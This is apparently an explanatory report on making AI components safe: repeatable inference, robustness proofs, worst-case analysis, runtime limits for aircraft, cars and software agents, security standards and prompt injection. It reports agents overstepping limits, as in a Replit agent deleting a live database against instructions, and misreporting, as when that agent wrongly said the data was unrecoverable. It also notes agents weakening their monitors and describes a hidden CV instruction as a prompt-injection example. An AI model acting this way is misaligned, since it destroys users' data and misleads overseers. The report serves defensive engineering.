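Two widely used open-source programs for running language models, SGLang and vLLM, have adopted the approach. SGLang did so within two weeks, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a repeatable mode, still in beta and off by default, for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the calculations repeatable in both training and running its latest model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports little loss of speed.

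These modes do not always deliver exact repeatability. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested them by varying the batch, splitting the prompt differently, and reusing stored results from earlier requests. They also compared generating a text token by token with processing the finished text at once. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every test, but one configuration of SGLang's mode matched in only 3 of 384 cases in the token-by-token comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, which is not on vLLM's list of tested models, both programs produced mismatches in all four kinds of test. A company that needs repeatability therefore has to test its own combination of model, software and hardware.

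Qin and colleagues also built their own program and proved mathematically that the way it schedules and stores requests cannot change a model's output, provided the underlying tools work correctly. The program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but more slowly than SGLang's.

Slower output has been the main obstacle to wider use of repeatable calculations. *CoRun* (2026) reports that they can cut a server's text output by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. Using repeatable calculations for that request slowed all eleven and cut the server's total output by 56%. *LLM-42* suggests that this may be why companies have mostly limited repeatable operation to debugging and checking.

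The slowdown from making outputs repeatable is shrinking, however. Xin and colleagues found that many of the fast calculations already give results that don't depend on the batch, and that outputs vary because the server chooses between calculations according to the batch size. Their method fixes this choice in advance for each kind of workload. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes.

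### What repeatability is good for

Repeatability makes faults easier to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug from August 2025 in the software that selects the most probable tokens. The selection went badly wrong only with some batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt that failed once could succeed on a retry. The bug's behaviour also changed when engineers turned on debugging tools. They would probably have found it sooner by running one prompt at many batch sizes and comparing the outputs, but that test is only useful if a healthy system gives identical results.

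Engineers also need repeatability for regression tests, which rerun old tests after a change to see whether anything has broken. A repeatable network helps with this only if the system around it is repeatable too. Bloomfield and colleagues could not rely on regression tests when they ran their automated golf cart in a simulator. The simulator took about a minute to process 57 seconds of data, and the delay accumulated. The timing also varied from run to run, so the cart's software received slightly different inputs each time. If the cart braked later after an update, either the update or the simulator could be the cause.

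After an accident, investigators want to replay what the AI did. If the component is repeatable, they need the recorded inputs, the exact version of the model and its software, and the random seed. If the output also depends on the other requests the server processed in the same batch, they would have to reconstruct those too, which is rarely possible.

If a component is repeatable, one run is enough to know what it does with a given input. Otherwise, a single successful test can be misleading. Suppose the less common continuation in the Feynman experiment had been a dangerous instruction. A tester who asked once would have had a 99.2% chance of missing it, and would have needed to ask about 370 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

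Determinism does not guarantee correct output. Qin and colleagues note that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing output that differs from what the model should produce. A program that always reports 150 °C is repeatable but useless as a thermometer. Repeatability can also make a failure more persistent, since running the network again on the same image will not correct a mistake.

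### When a small change in the input matters

A repeatable network can still respond very differently to two inputs that look the same to a person. In the laboratory, Bloomfield and colleagues placed an object at a fixed, safe distance from the golf cart. In some video frames, the cart's software classified the object as too close and sent a brake signal, and a single signal was enough to bring the cart to a complete stop. They proposed that the cart should brake only after several signals in a row, which would prevent most false stops but slightly delay the real ones.

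The output of conventional software can also change suddenly. The reactor's trip does nothing at 169.9 °C and shuts off the feed at 170.1 °C. This is not a problem because engineers chose the threshold and can test on both sides of it. In a neural network, training determines where the output changes, and camera images can vary in too many ways for engineers to search them all for those changes.

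A simplified network shows how a tiny change can have such a large effect (the figures are illustrative). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, each between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each value by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A total above zero means "pedestrian", and for this image the total is 3. Now change every brightness value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image, always in the direction that lowers the total. The total falls by:

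150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The new total is −2.9, so the network no longer reports a pedestrian, although nobody could see the difference between the images. Changes in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by only about 0.015, so testing with random noise would suggest that the network was very stable. Real networks are more complicated but have the same weakness. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made an invisible change to a photograph that a network had classified as a panda with 58% confidence, and the network then classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

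### What a proof of robustness covers

Formal robustness verification proves mathematically that no bad example exists within a stated distance of an input, instead of searching for one. In the simplified network, if no brightness value changes by more than ε, the total cannot change by more than 150,528 × 0.01 × ε, or about 1,505ε. The total of 3 therefore stays positive as long as ε is below about 0.002, which is roughly half of one brightness step. The proof covers every possible image within that distance, which no number of tests could do.

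Real networks are harder to verify because they have many layers. A typical artificial neuron passes on its total if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a verification program may have to consider both cases for each neuron. With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Programs can rule out most of them without checking each one, and in 2017 researchers used this approach to prove properties of 300-neuron networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance. Other programs calculate limits on each layer's output, which is faster, but the limits may be too loose to show whether a property holds. By 2023, tools combining the two approaches could prove robustness for some image networks with millions of weights, generally for very small changes to the input.

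For larger networks, engineers can use randomised smoothing, which gives a statistical guarantee. The system adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that this worked for a network with about 25 million weights. The smoothed network classified 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee that no change up to a certain total size could alter the answer. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, the largest such change would move each brightness value by only a third of a step. The method also shows that robustness and repeatability are separate properties, because it uses random noise to make the answer more stable.

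A proof of robustness establishes that a network's answer stays the same near a particular input, but that answer may be wrong. If a network classifies a wheelchair user as a statue, a verification program may be able to prove that it will do so for every similar image. The proof also does not cover larger changes that are common in practice, such as the person turning round or fog coming down. Engineers can prove more when the input is simple. For example, if a network's only inputs are temperature, pressure and flow, they may be able to verify it over the whole operating domain rather than around selected examples.

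### Assuming the worst output

In deterministic safety analysis, "deterministic" describes the method of analysis rather than the equipment, so the equipment need not be repeatable or robust. Engineers routinely analyze relays that fail at random, for example. They may use rough frequencies to decide which faults to include, but they then assume that each included fault happens and calculate its consequences using pessimistic values for everything uncertain.

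They can treat an AI component in the same way by assuming that it gives the worst output it is physically able to give, at the worst moment. Suppose the reactor's owner lets a neural network set the speed of the feed pump. The worst output is full speed during a loss of cooling water. The engineers work out the highest temperature the vessel could reach (the figures are again illustrative):

| Assumption | Temperature in the vessel |
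| --- | --- |
| The trip's limit | 170 °C |
| The sensor reads 2 °C too low, so the trip acts late | 172 °C |
| The feed valve takes two seconds to close, while the vessel warms by 1 °C per second | 174 °C |
| Feed already in the vessel reacts and adds 4 °C | 178 °C |

The vessel stays below 180 °C, the temperature at which the reaction speeds itself up, even if the network gives a different answer every time or reverses its output whenever a reading changes by a hundredth of a degree. But if the owner fitted a pump that doubled the heating rate and the amount of unreacted feed, the vessel would reach 184 °C, even with the same network. Lowering the trip's limit to 165 °C would reduce that peak to 179 °C but would cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

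The worst output may be a missing one, a late one, or one frozen at an old value. A sequence of outputs can also be worse than any single one, so the 4 °C has to cover the most unreacted feed that any pattern of pump speeds could leave in the vessel. Nuclear practice would normally also assume one failure in the protection system. If that failure were a stuck feed valve, the present trip could not stop the feed, and the owner would need a second valve.

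Components with few possible outputs are the easiest to analyse. Adelard gives the example of face recognition for access control, which developers can bias towards refusing entry. Under the worst-output assumption, engineers check the consequences of both answers. Admitting a stranger is obviously dangerous, but refusing an operator who has to reach a control panel in an emergency could be dangerous too, in which case the operator needs another way in.

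Under this assumption, engineers still need the limiter or another conventional part to restrict how often the network drives the vessel to its limit. A network that did so every day would place far more demands on the trip than the safety case allows for.

Some systems cannot pass the analysis. The worst output of a car's perception system is a report that the road is empty when a pedestrian is in front of the car. Unless another part of the car can detect the pedestrian, that output would lead to a collision.

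## Where a fixed limit on AI behaviour can be written

The reactor's limiter can restrain a neural network because engineers can write down a fixed limit, which is that the network must never move the cooling valve outside 40% to 60%. An ordinary program checks this by reading one number. Engineers can't write such a limit for a car's perception system, because "the road is empty" is often the right output. To write a fixed limit, they have to know where the danger begins, have sensors they trust to measure how close the system is to that point, and have an action that is still safe there. They can come closest to meeting these conditions for aircraft. Meeting them is harder for cars and software agents, and hardest for written advice.

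### Keeping two aircraft apart

Two aircraft must never be at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (about 150 m) apart. Engineers call a breach of this rule a near mid-air collision. A program can check the rule using a handful of numbers that give the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft.

ACAS Xu steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Once a second it gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, or no turn. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the answers in a very large table. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the memory.

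The table gives the right output for each situation, which is a clearer specification than most learned components have. Even so, according to *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, networks like these cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive verification that they are safe. Most researchers have worked on proofs about single decisions, for instance that the networks command a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Such a proof does not show that the aircraft will miss each other, because the advisory can change every second and a series of turns that each look reasonable may still end in a collision.

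Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks together with the moving aircraft, which engineers call closed-loop verification. They made the problem easy for the networks by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys every advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A system that fails under these conditions has no claim to be safe in real ones. They then worked backwards from the collisions:

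1. They divided all possible near mid-air collisions into about 1.27 million groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were also closing vertically.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier situations and kept the ones in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
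4. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained, which proved that group of collisions impossible, or until the aircraft were more than 10 nautical miles apart, where the system is not yet active. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. They replayed the dangerous encounters on the original networks without rounding, to see whether the collisions were real.

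The search found real collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but could not get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft was already moving clear of an intruder catching up from behind, but the networks turned it back into the intruder's path. A third followed a sudden switch from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so its bearing jumped from −180° to 180°, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input caused the collision.

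Random testing would easily miss some of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated encounters at constant altitude, they found about 17 collisions in every 1.5 million simulations. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, they found about one in 21 million. A developer who ran 1.5 million of these simulations would usually see no collisions.

Bak and Tran proved the system safe only with rounded inputs, and only when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, around the speed of sound, which few unmanned aircraft reach. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found collisions again. The networks came from an early prototype, so these results do not describe later versions of ACAS Xu. Bak and Tran suggest that a finished product could keep the rounding. The networks would then behave like a large table that engineers can check case by case, though they would usually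 perform slightly worse.

Even a complete proof would depend on assumptions about the intruder aircraft. If the intruder is faster than the aircraft being advised and deliberately turns towards it, no advisory can guarantee that the two will stay apart.

### Learned controllers in flight

Engineers can also apply the separation rule in flight by checking a learned component's plan before the aircraft follows it. In 2021 Boeing demonstrated a learned collision-avoidance planner on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how the planner produces a complete detour as 20 points spaced 20 seconds apart, which the aircraft's existing controller follows. The planner avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. Most failures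 began with the aircraft already too close together, but the paper still concludes that the planner needs a separate safety layer.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes such a layer, built by Collins Aerospace. A monitor predicts the intruder's path, compares it with two plans, one from the neural network and one from a conventional backup planner, and selects the plan for the aircraft to follow. Collins also ran the system with a deliberately defective network, which is a good test because the design is supposed to keep the aircraft safe however bad the network is. The monitor received the intruder's position over ADS-B, a radio signal that aircraft use to report their positions, so it could not protect against an aircraft that did not transmit.

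The US Air Force has gone further with the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 fighter modified for testing flight controls. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Force proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when it installed learned controllers in 2022.

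In 2023 those controllers flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour and as close as 2,000 feet. The programme made 21 test flights, and Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often the automatic trips activated. Even 21 flights without any failure would show only that the failure rate was below about one in seven flights, at 95% confidence. The Air Force could accept this uncertainty because it was relying on the trips and the safety pilot.

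The tests have since become more ambitious. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 learned controllers used live data from an infrared sensor to fly 27 intercepts of other aircraft over eight flights. In the same month, the Air Force tested improved safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users, according to *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler). In July, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced that AI was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet under human supervision (DARPA, 2026).

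A safety trip ends the experiment, which is a nuisance if the aircraft has to operate close to its limits. A newer system called Guardrails adjusts the commands gradually instead. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested it on the X-62A in September 2024. Guardrails repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a backup manoeuvre, which is a level turn through 180 degrees. It calculates the smallest margin, *h*, that the aircraft would have from any limit during that manoeuvre, and mixes two commands accordingly:

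command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β*h*)

The constant β determines how early the backup begins to take over. If β were 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup would contribute less than 1% of the command at a margin of 500 feet and 37% at 100 feet, and it would have full control when no margin is left.

For one test, the engineers set an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. In others they added a boundary that the aircraft must not cross, or limited the load on the pilot to between 0.2 and 4 g. Pilots then tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary throughout, but the load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails had capped the commanded load correctly, but the real aircraft overshot the command because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the engineers' model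 assumed. The model treats the aircraft as a single point flying without wind, and the mathematical guarantee holds only as far as that model is accurate. Singletary and colleagues suggest a larger margin or a better model to prevent the overshoot.

These tests applied the limits to a human pilot, so they do not show how a learned controller would behave near them, although a pilot trying to break the limits is a demanding substitute. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, did enforce position and speed limits on neural networks, but they used small drones in place of spacecraft.

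Limits on altitude, position and load need only conventional instruments, which is a large part of their appeal. But they protect only against dangers that engineers have listed. During some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which none of the limits covered. Singletary and colleagues now propose further limits to prevent this. Guardrails also had no rule about other aircraft.

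### A safe following distance for cars

The best-known fixed rules for self-driving cars are called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the company Mobileye, published them in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. One of the rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car ahead, so that it can stop in time even if that car suddenly brakes as hard as possible:

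*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*B*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes a time *ρ* to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at *a* until then. It then brakes at *b*, the least braking its designers can count on. The car ahead brakes at *B*, the hardest braking they consider plausible. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

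Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerating at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the car ahead stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The required distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 m in two seconds, so this distance matches the two-second gap that many drivers learn to keep.

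The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows by changing one at a time.

| Change to the example | Required distance |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40 m |
| The car behind can count on braking at 8 m/s² | 13 m |
| The car behind can count on only 3 m/s², for instance on a wet road | 59 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 57 m |
| The car ahead is stationary | 65 m |

If the designers choose cautious values, the car leaves a gap that other drivers will move into, but with optimistic values the formula no longer covers the worst case. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, lists the kinds of assumption such a model must make about other road users but does not set the values. Choosing them is partly a decision about acceptable risk, much like choosing a tolerable frequency for the reactor.

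Once someone has set the values in a rule for safe following distance, a short program can apply the rule, braking if the neural network that plans the car's route would bring it too close to the car ahead. Engineers can prove that a car obeying the rule will not run into the car ahead, as long as the rule's assumptions hold, without knowing anything about the network.

The program needs the position and speed of the car ahead as inputs. If the perception system reports that car's speed as 22 metres per second instead of 20, the program calculates a required distance of 35 metres, which is 5 metres too short. Engineers can allow for an error of this size by measuring how accurate the sensors are and adding a margin.

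No margin helps if the perception system misses the car ahead. The program then has no distance to put into the formula, or it uses the distance to the next car along, perhaps 90 m away, and correctly calculates that 90 m is more than enough. It then lets the network drive into the missed car. Late detection is also dangerous. On the assumptions above, if the perception system first reports a stationary car at 50 m, the approaching car will still hit it at about 11 metres per second (40 km/h).

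Bloomfield and Rushby separate the problem of perceiving the world from that of enforcing acceptable behaviour given a model of it. The following-distance rule solves only the second. An ordinary radar can often measure the distance to a car directly ahead without AI, so this is one of the easier cases. Other RSS rules cover giving way and driving carefully where a pedestrian might be hidden. To apply those, a program has to work out which vehicles are in which lane, who has priority and what could be behind a parked van, and that usually takes a learned component.

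Some crashes would remain even with perfect perception. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rules so that a car following them will not be to blame for a crash, which is a weaker aim than preventing every crash. For example, a car waiting at a red light breaks no rule when another driver hits it from behind.

### Permissions for software agents

An AI agent edits files, sends messages and runs commands through other software, which can block these actions. Sensing is much easier here than on the road because the program that enforces a limit receives the exact command and does not have to interpret an image. The hard part is deciding which commands are harmful. Deleting a database is routine if it is a test copy, but disastrous if it holds a company's only customer records.

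Companies can avoid some of these judgements by limiting what an agent can do. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available protections, most of which come from ordinary computer security. The table lists five of them.

| Rule | What the enforcing software has to know | What the rule cannot catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least privilege: the agent can use only the tools and data that its task requires | Which account is asking, and for what | Misuse of access that the task does require |
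| Separate credentials: the agent has its own accounts, and none of them opens the live system | Which systems each account can open | Damage within the systems it can open |
| Reversible actions: the software saves the old version before every change | How to restore the earlier state | Actions that nobody can take back, such as sending an email |
| Spending and rate limits | The running total of money spent or actions taken | Harm that stays below the limit |
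| Approval for destructive commands | Which commands are destructive | Harm from a command missing from the list, or one that a person approves without thinking |

Spending and rate limits resemble the reactor's limiter most closely, because they bound the harm without requiring judgement about individual actions. Suppose an agent maintains a list of 10,000 customers and its account can delete at most 20 records an hour. If it starts deleting records by mistake and an employee notices after three hours, the company has lost at most 60 records. Without the limit, it could have lost all 10,000 within seconds. The limit would also get in the way if the company wanted to remove half the list, and a person would then have to do the job or raise the limit.

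In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs programs. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 company executives. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data.

Lemkin told the agent in text to stop making changes, but nothing in the software enforced the instruction. If the agent's credentials had given it access only to a test copy of the database, the same command would have destroyed the copy and left the live records intact. Replit announced afterwards that it would separate test and live databases automatically. Requiring human approval for deletions would also have prevented the loss, if the database had enforced it.

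In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini command-line agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. Because the folder did not exist, each move renamed a file to the folder's name and overwrote the previous file. An approval rule for destructive commands might not have helped, because "move" looks harmless and would probably not have been on the list. Making actions reversible would have saved the files, because the computer would have kept a copy of each one whatever command the agent used.

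An agent with an internet connection could also do harm outside the company that uses it. Suppose a company asks an agent to collect published health statistics, and the agent tries to break into a government portal that holds private medical records. Least privilege applied to the network would stop the agent, whatever its goal, because a firewall can allow connections only to a short list of addresses that the task needs, which would not include the portal. However, the agent could not then search the web freely, which is often what people want it for.

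Agents have also weakened the monitoring meant to supervise them, so companies have to enforce these limits where the agent cannot change them. For example, the bank or payment service should enforce a spending limit, and the database's permissions should block deletions. Limits in a settings file that the agent can edit are little better than Lemkin's instruction.

Human approval is the weakest of the five rules when people have to give it often. Someone who receives 200 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless, may grow as complacent as Uber's operator and approve them without reading them. Companies can keep approval useful by reserving it for a few irreversible actions and relying on the other rules for everything else.

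No set of permissions can ensure that an agent does its job well. An agent allowed to send email can pass every permission check and still send a customer the wrong price. Qi and colleagues also point out that a small error early in a long task can grow into a serious one later. An agent might misread a report, order the wrong part and schedule a repair around it, using only the tools it needs and staying within its budget. The enforcing software would allow each step because each command is permitted. The rules do limit how large and how permanent the damage can be.

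### Advice and open-ended text

When the output is advice, the harm comes from what the words mean to the reader. A chatbot has no equivalent of the 500-foot limit because no measurable quantity separates a helpful answer from a harmful one.

Developers sometimes try lists of forbidden words, which are easy for a program to detect but are a poor guide to danger. Suppose a company blocks every answer that mentions mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas. The filter would stop malicious instructions, but it would also stop a warning to someone cleaning a bathroom, and it would miss an answer that used brand names for the chemicals.

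Engineers can sometimes find a fixed limit for part of a chatbot's answer. The usual maximum dose of paracetamol for an adult is 4 grams a day, so a program could extract the dose from the chatbot's advice and block anything higher. This rule would catch some dangerous mistakes, but it would not stop the chatbot from recommending 4 grams to someone with liver disease or someone already taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. To cover those cases, the program would need facts about the person that may never come up in the conversation.

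Adelard mentions summarising plant data for operators as a possible use of language models in the nuclear industry. An ordinary program could compare every number in the summary with the plant's records and reject any that do not match. But a summary that left out the one temperature that had started to rise would still pass, because the remaining numbers would all match. To detect the omission, the program would need a rule that identified which readings mattered at that moment. Engineers can write such a rule for a list of alarms that the summary must always include, but not for an unusual combination of readings that nobody has thought of.

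The limit can also be written as a general principle. Bloomfield and Rushby include rules based on ethics and on "constitutions" among the ways to enforce acceptable behaviour. A rule such as "do not give advice that would harm the user" is easy to write, but a conventional program cannot tell whether a particular answer breaks it. A person or another AI model has to judge the answer and its likely effects, so enforcement is as uncertain as that judgement, even if the rule itself is fixed.

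A learned filter is a model trained on answers that people have labelled as acceptable or harmful. Developers can measure how often it agrees with those labels, but people may disagree about the labels. For example, an explanation of how a drug affects the heart may be useful to a nurse but dangerous for someone who intends to take an overdose. The filter may also miss the same answers that the chatbot gets wrong, especially if both learned from similar text.

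Even a good filter flags mostly harmless answers when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful answers but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it flags 95 harmful answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged answers is harmful. The other five harmful answers still reach users. If the developers lower the filter's threshold to catch those five, they will block even more harmless answers.

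Human reviewers could not read all million answers. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 8,300 hours, or more than 1,000 people working eight hours each. The flagged answers alone would take about 84 hours, which eleven people could manage. But those reviewers would never see the five harmful answers the filter missed, so the company would also have to review a random sample of the answers the filter let through. Only about one in 200,000 of those would be harmful. To confirm a rate that low with 95% confidence, by the usual formula, reviewers would need to read about 600,000 of them without finding a harmful one.

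Reviewing an AI's answers before anyone receives them is more practical when there are few answers and each one matters. A pharmacist with access to the patient's record could check every dose that a hospital's AI suggests. The hospital would then rely mainly on the pharmacist's skill and attention, so its safety case would need evidence about both.

A company can also regain a fixed limit by giving up open-ended text. The hospital could restrict its AI to choosing among 200 answers that clinicians have written and approved, much as ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories. An ordinary program could then guarantee that patients receive only those answers. The AI might still give one patient an answer that is right for another, so the clinicians would have to make each answer safe for anyone who might receive it.

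## Whether security standards hold when the AI can be manipulated

A hospital whose AI chooses among 200 approved answers has to plan for the AI's mistakes and for attackers who want it to choose the wrong answer. Security standards deal with attackers, but they mostly assume that an attacker gets in through a stolen password, a badly written program or an unguarded network, all routes that engineers know how to close. An attacker can also manipulate an AI component through the material it learns from or reads, without breaking into anything. Security agencies agree that established practice still applies to AI, but they doubt that it is enough.

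### The case that AI is software

*Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), a report for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, argues that AI is in essence software, so measures that protect software can protect AI too. It sorts attacks on AI under the three traditional aims of security. Copying a model by questioning it breaches confidentiality, corrupting its training data breaches integrity, and sending inputs designed to slow it down breaches availability.

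Many of the remedies are therefore old as well. Bezombes and colleagues recommend ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 for managing and controlling information security, and ISO 9001 for quality management. Existing quality standards deal with data manipulation, for example, which includes corrupting training data. But the standards don't mention AI, so engineers need guidance explaining that existing rules cover such problems.

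In November 2023, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 15 other countries published guidelines that follow this approach. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment and maintenance, and stay close to existing advice on secure software. They also warn of "novel security vulnerabilities" that developers must consider alongside the familiar ones.

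According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, these guidelines and a British code of practice became the basis of a European standard. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, published it as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). It contains 13 principles, and European countries had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it said AI posed a challenge that traditional software had not. A security engineer would still recognise most of the requirements.

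The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has moved more slowly. It is adapting its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to five uses of AI, including language-model assistants, predictive models and agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still offered only a discussion draft, for predictive models. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order of September 2026 directed US agencies to use the new term.) NIST is also reviewing comments on its *Cyber SI Profile*, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft published in November, classifies attacks on AI and the defences against them. The draft includes a new index of attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). American companies therefore have the general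 frameworks, but much of the guidance that Bezombes and colleagues asked for in 2023 is unfinished.

### What carries over

The table shows how the 2023 guidelines and ETSI's standard apply four established practices to AI.

| Practice | Application to an AI component |
| --- | --- |
| Supply-chain checks | Treat a model from another company as untrusted code, open it in isolation, and repeat the supplier's tests |
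| Access control | Give the AI only the permissions it needs, keep training separate from other work, and limit how fast outsiders can query the model |
| Logging | Record what users and the AI do, what goes into the model, and every change to its standing instructions |
| Incident response | Prepare a plan for attacks on the AI, keep offline backups, and be able to restore a version known to be good |

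Existing security practices stop some attacks on AI components. A model file can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone opens it, and isolating the file protects against that code whatever the model has learned. Developers can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so a customer whose file matches the published hash has the file the developer released. The match doesn't show whether the developer trained the model on sound data.

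Incident response needs more adaptation for AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices build on NIST's existing framework but address an unusual kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's controls without instruction from the operator or an attacker. Instead of finding and shutting out an intruder, responders have to stop the company's own agent and strengthen its containment before they let it resume. The agencies also want companies to validate and secure the monitors that watch the agent.

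### Gaps that Bezombes and colleagues found

Bezombes and colleagues claim only that general standards can partly reduce the risks. One difficulty is that ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, so a company can comply with both and still build an AI system that is easy to manipulate. Suitable protection depends on what each system does and who might attack it.

Another gap is in tracing where the contents of an AI component came from. Quality standards let an auditor trace how people carried out a process, but an AI component may contain data from many sources, altered several times, and parts of other companies' models. Bezombes and colleagues found that developers had largely not solved this problem in practice. They also thought that defences against corrupted data and misleading inputs were still too immature for a complete standard.

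One suggested way to detect some attacks is to check whether a model's accuracy has changed, but this works better for massive attacks than for specific ones. Suppose a model inspects 100,000 parts a day and gets 1% of them wrong. It makes about 1,000 errors a day, and the number varies by 30 or so from day to day. If an attacker causes ten more errors, the increase will not be noticeable in the total, even if those errors involve the parts that matter most.

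Bezombes and colleagues point out that adding protective parts also changes the security risks. They mention a self-driving car that deactivates itself when a supervising system detects abnormal conditions that might indicate an attack. This gives attackers a new target, because someone who can imitate those conditions can stop the car. If stopping is dangerous, as it can be on a motorway, engineers have to protect the supervising system against deliberate false alarms as well as missed attacks.

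### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection exposes a major difference between language models and conventional software. An attacker places text in an email, web page or document, and a language model that reads it follows it as an instruction. Security engineers often compare this to SQL injection, a database attack known for nearly 30 years. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C warned that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that prompt injection can be fixed in the same way.

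SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a customer by name. If the programmer builds the command by joining some SQL to whatever the visitor types, a visitor can type more SQL instead of a name, and the database will carry it out. A parameterised query prevents this. The programmer sends the database a complete command with a placeholder for the name, and the database treats whatever the visitor types as a name to search for, even if it contains SQL.

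This fix works because a database, unlike a language model, handles commands and values differently. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The request and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. If the applicant has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, nothing in the model's design marks that sentence as part of the CV rather than the request.

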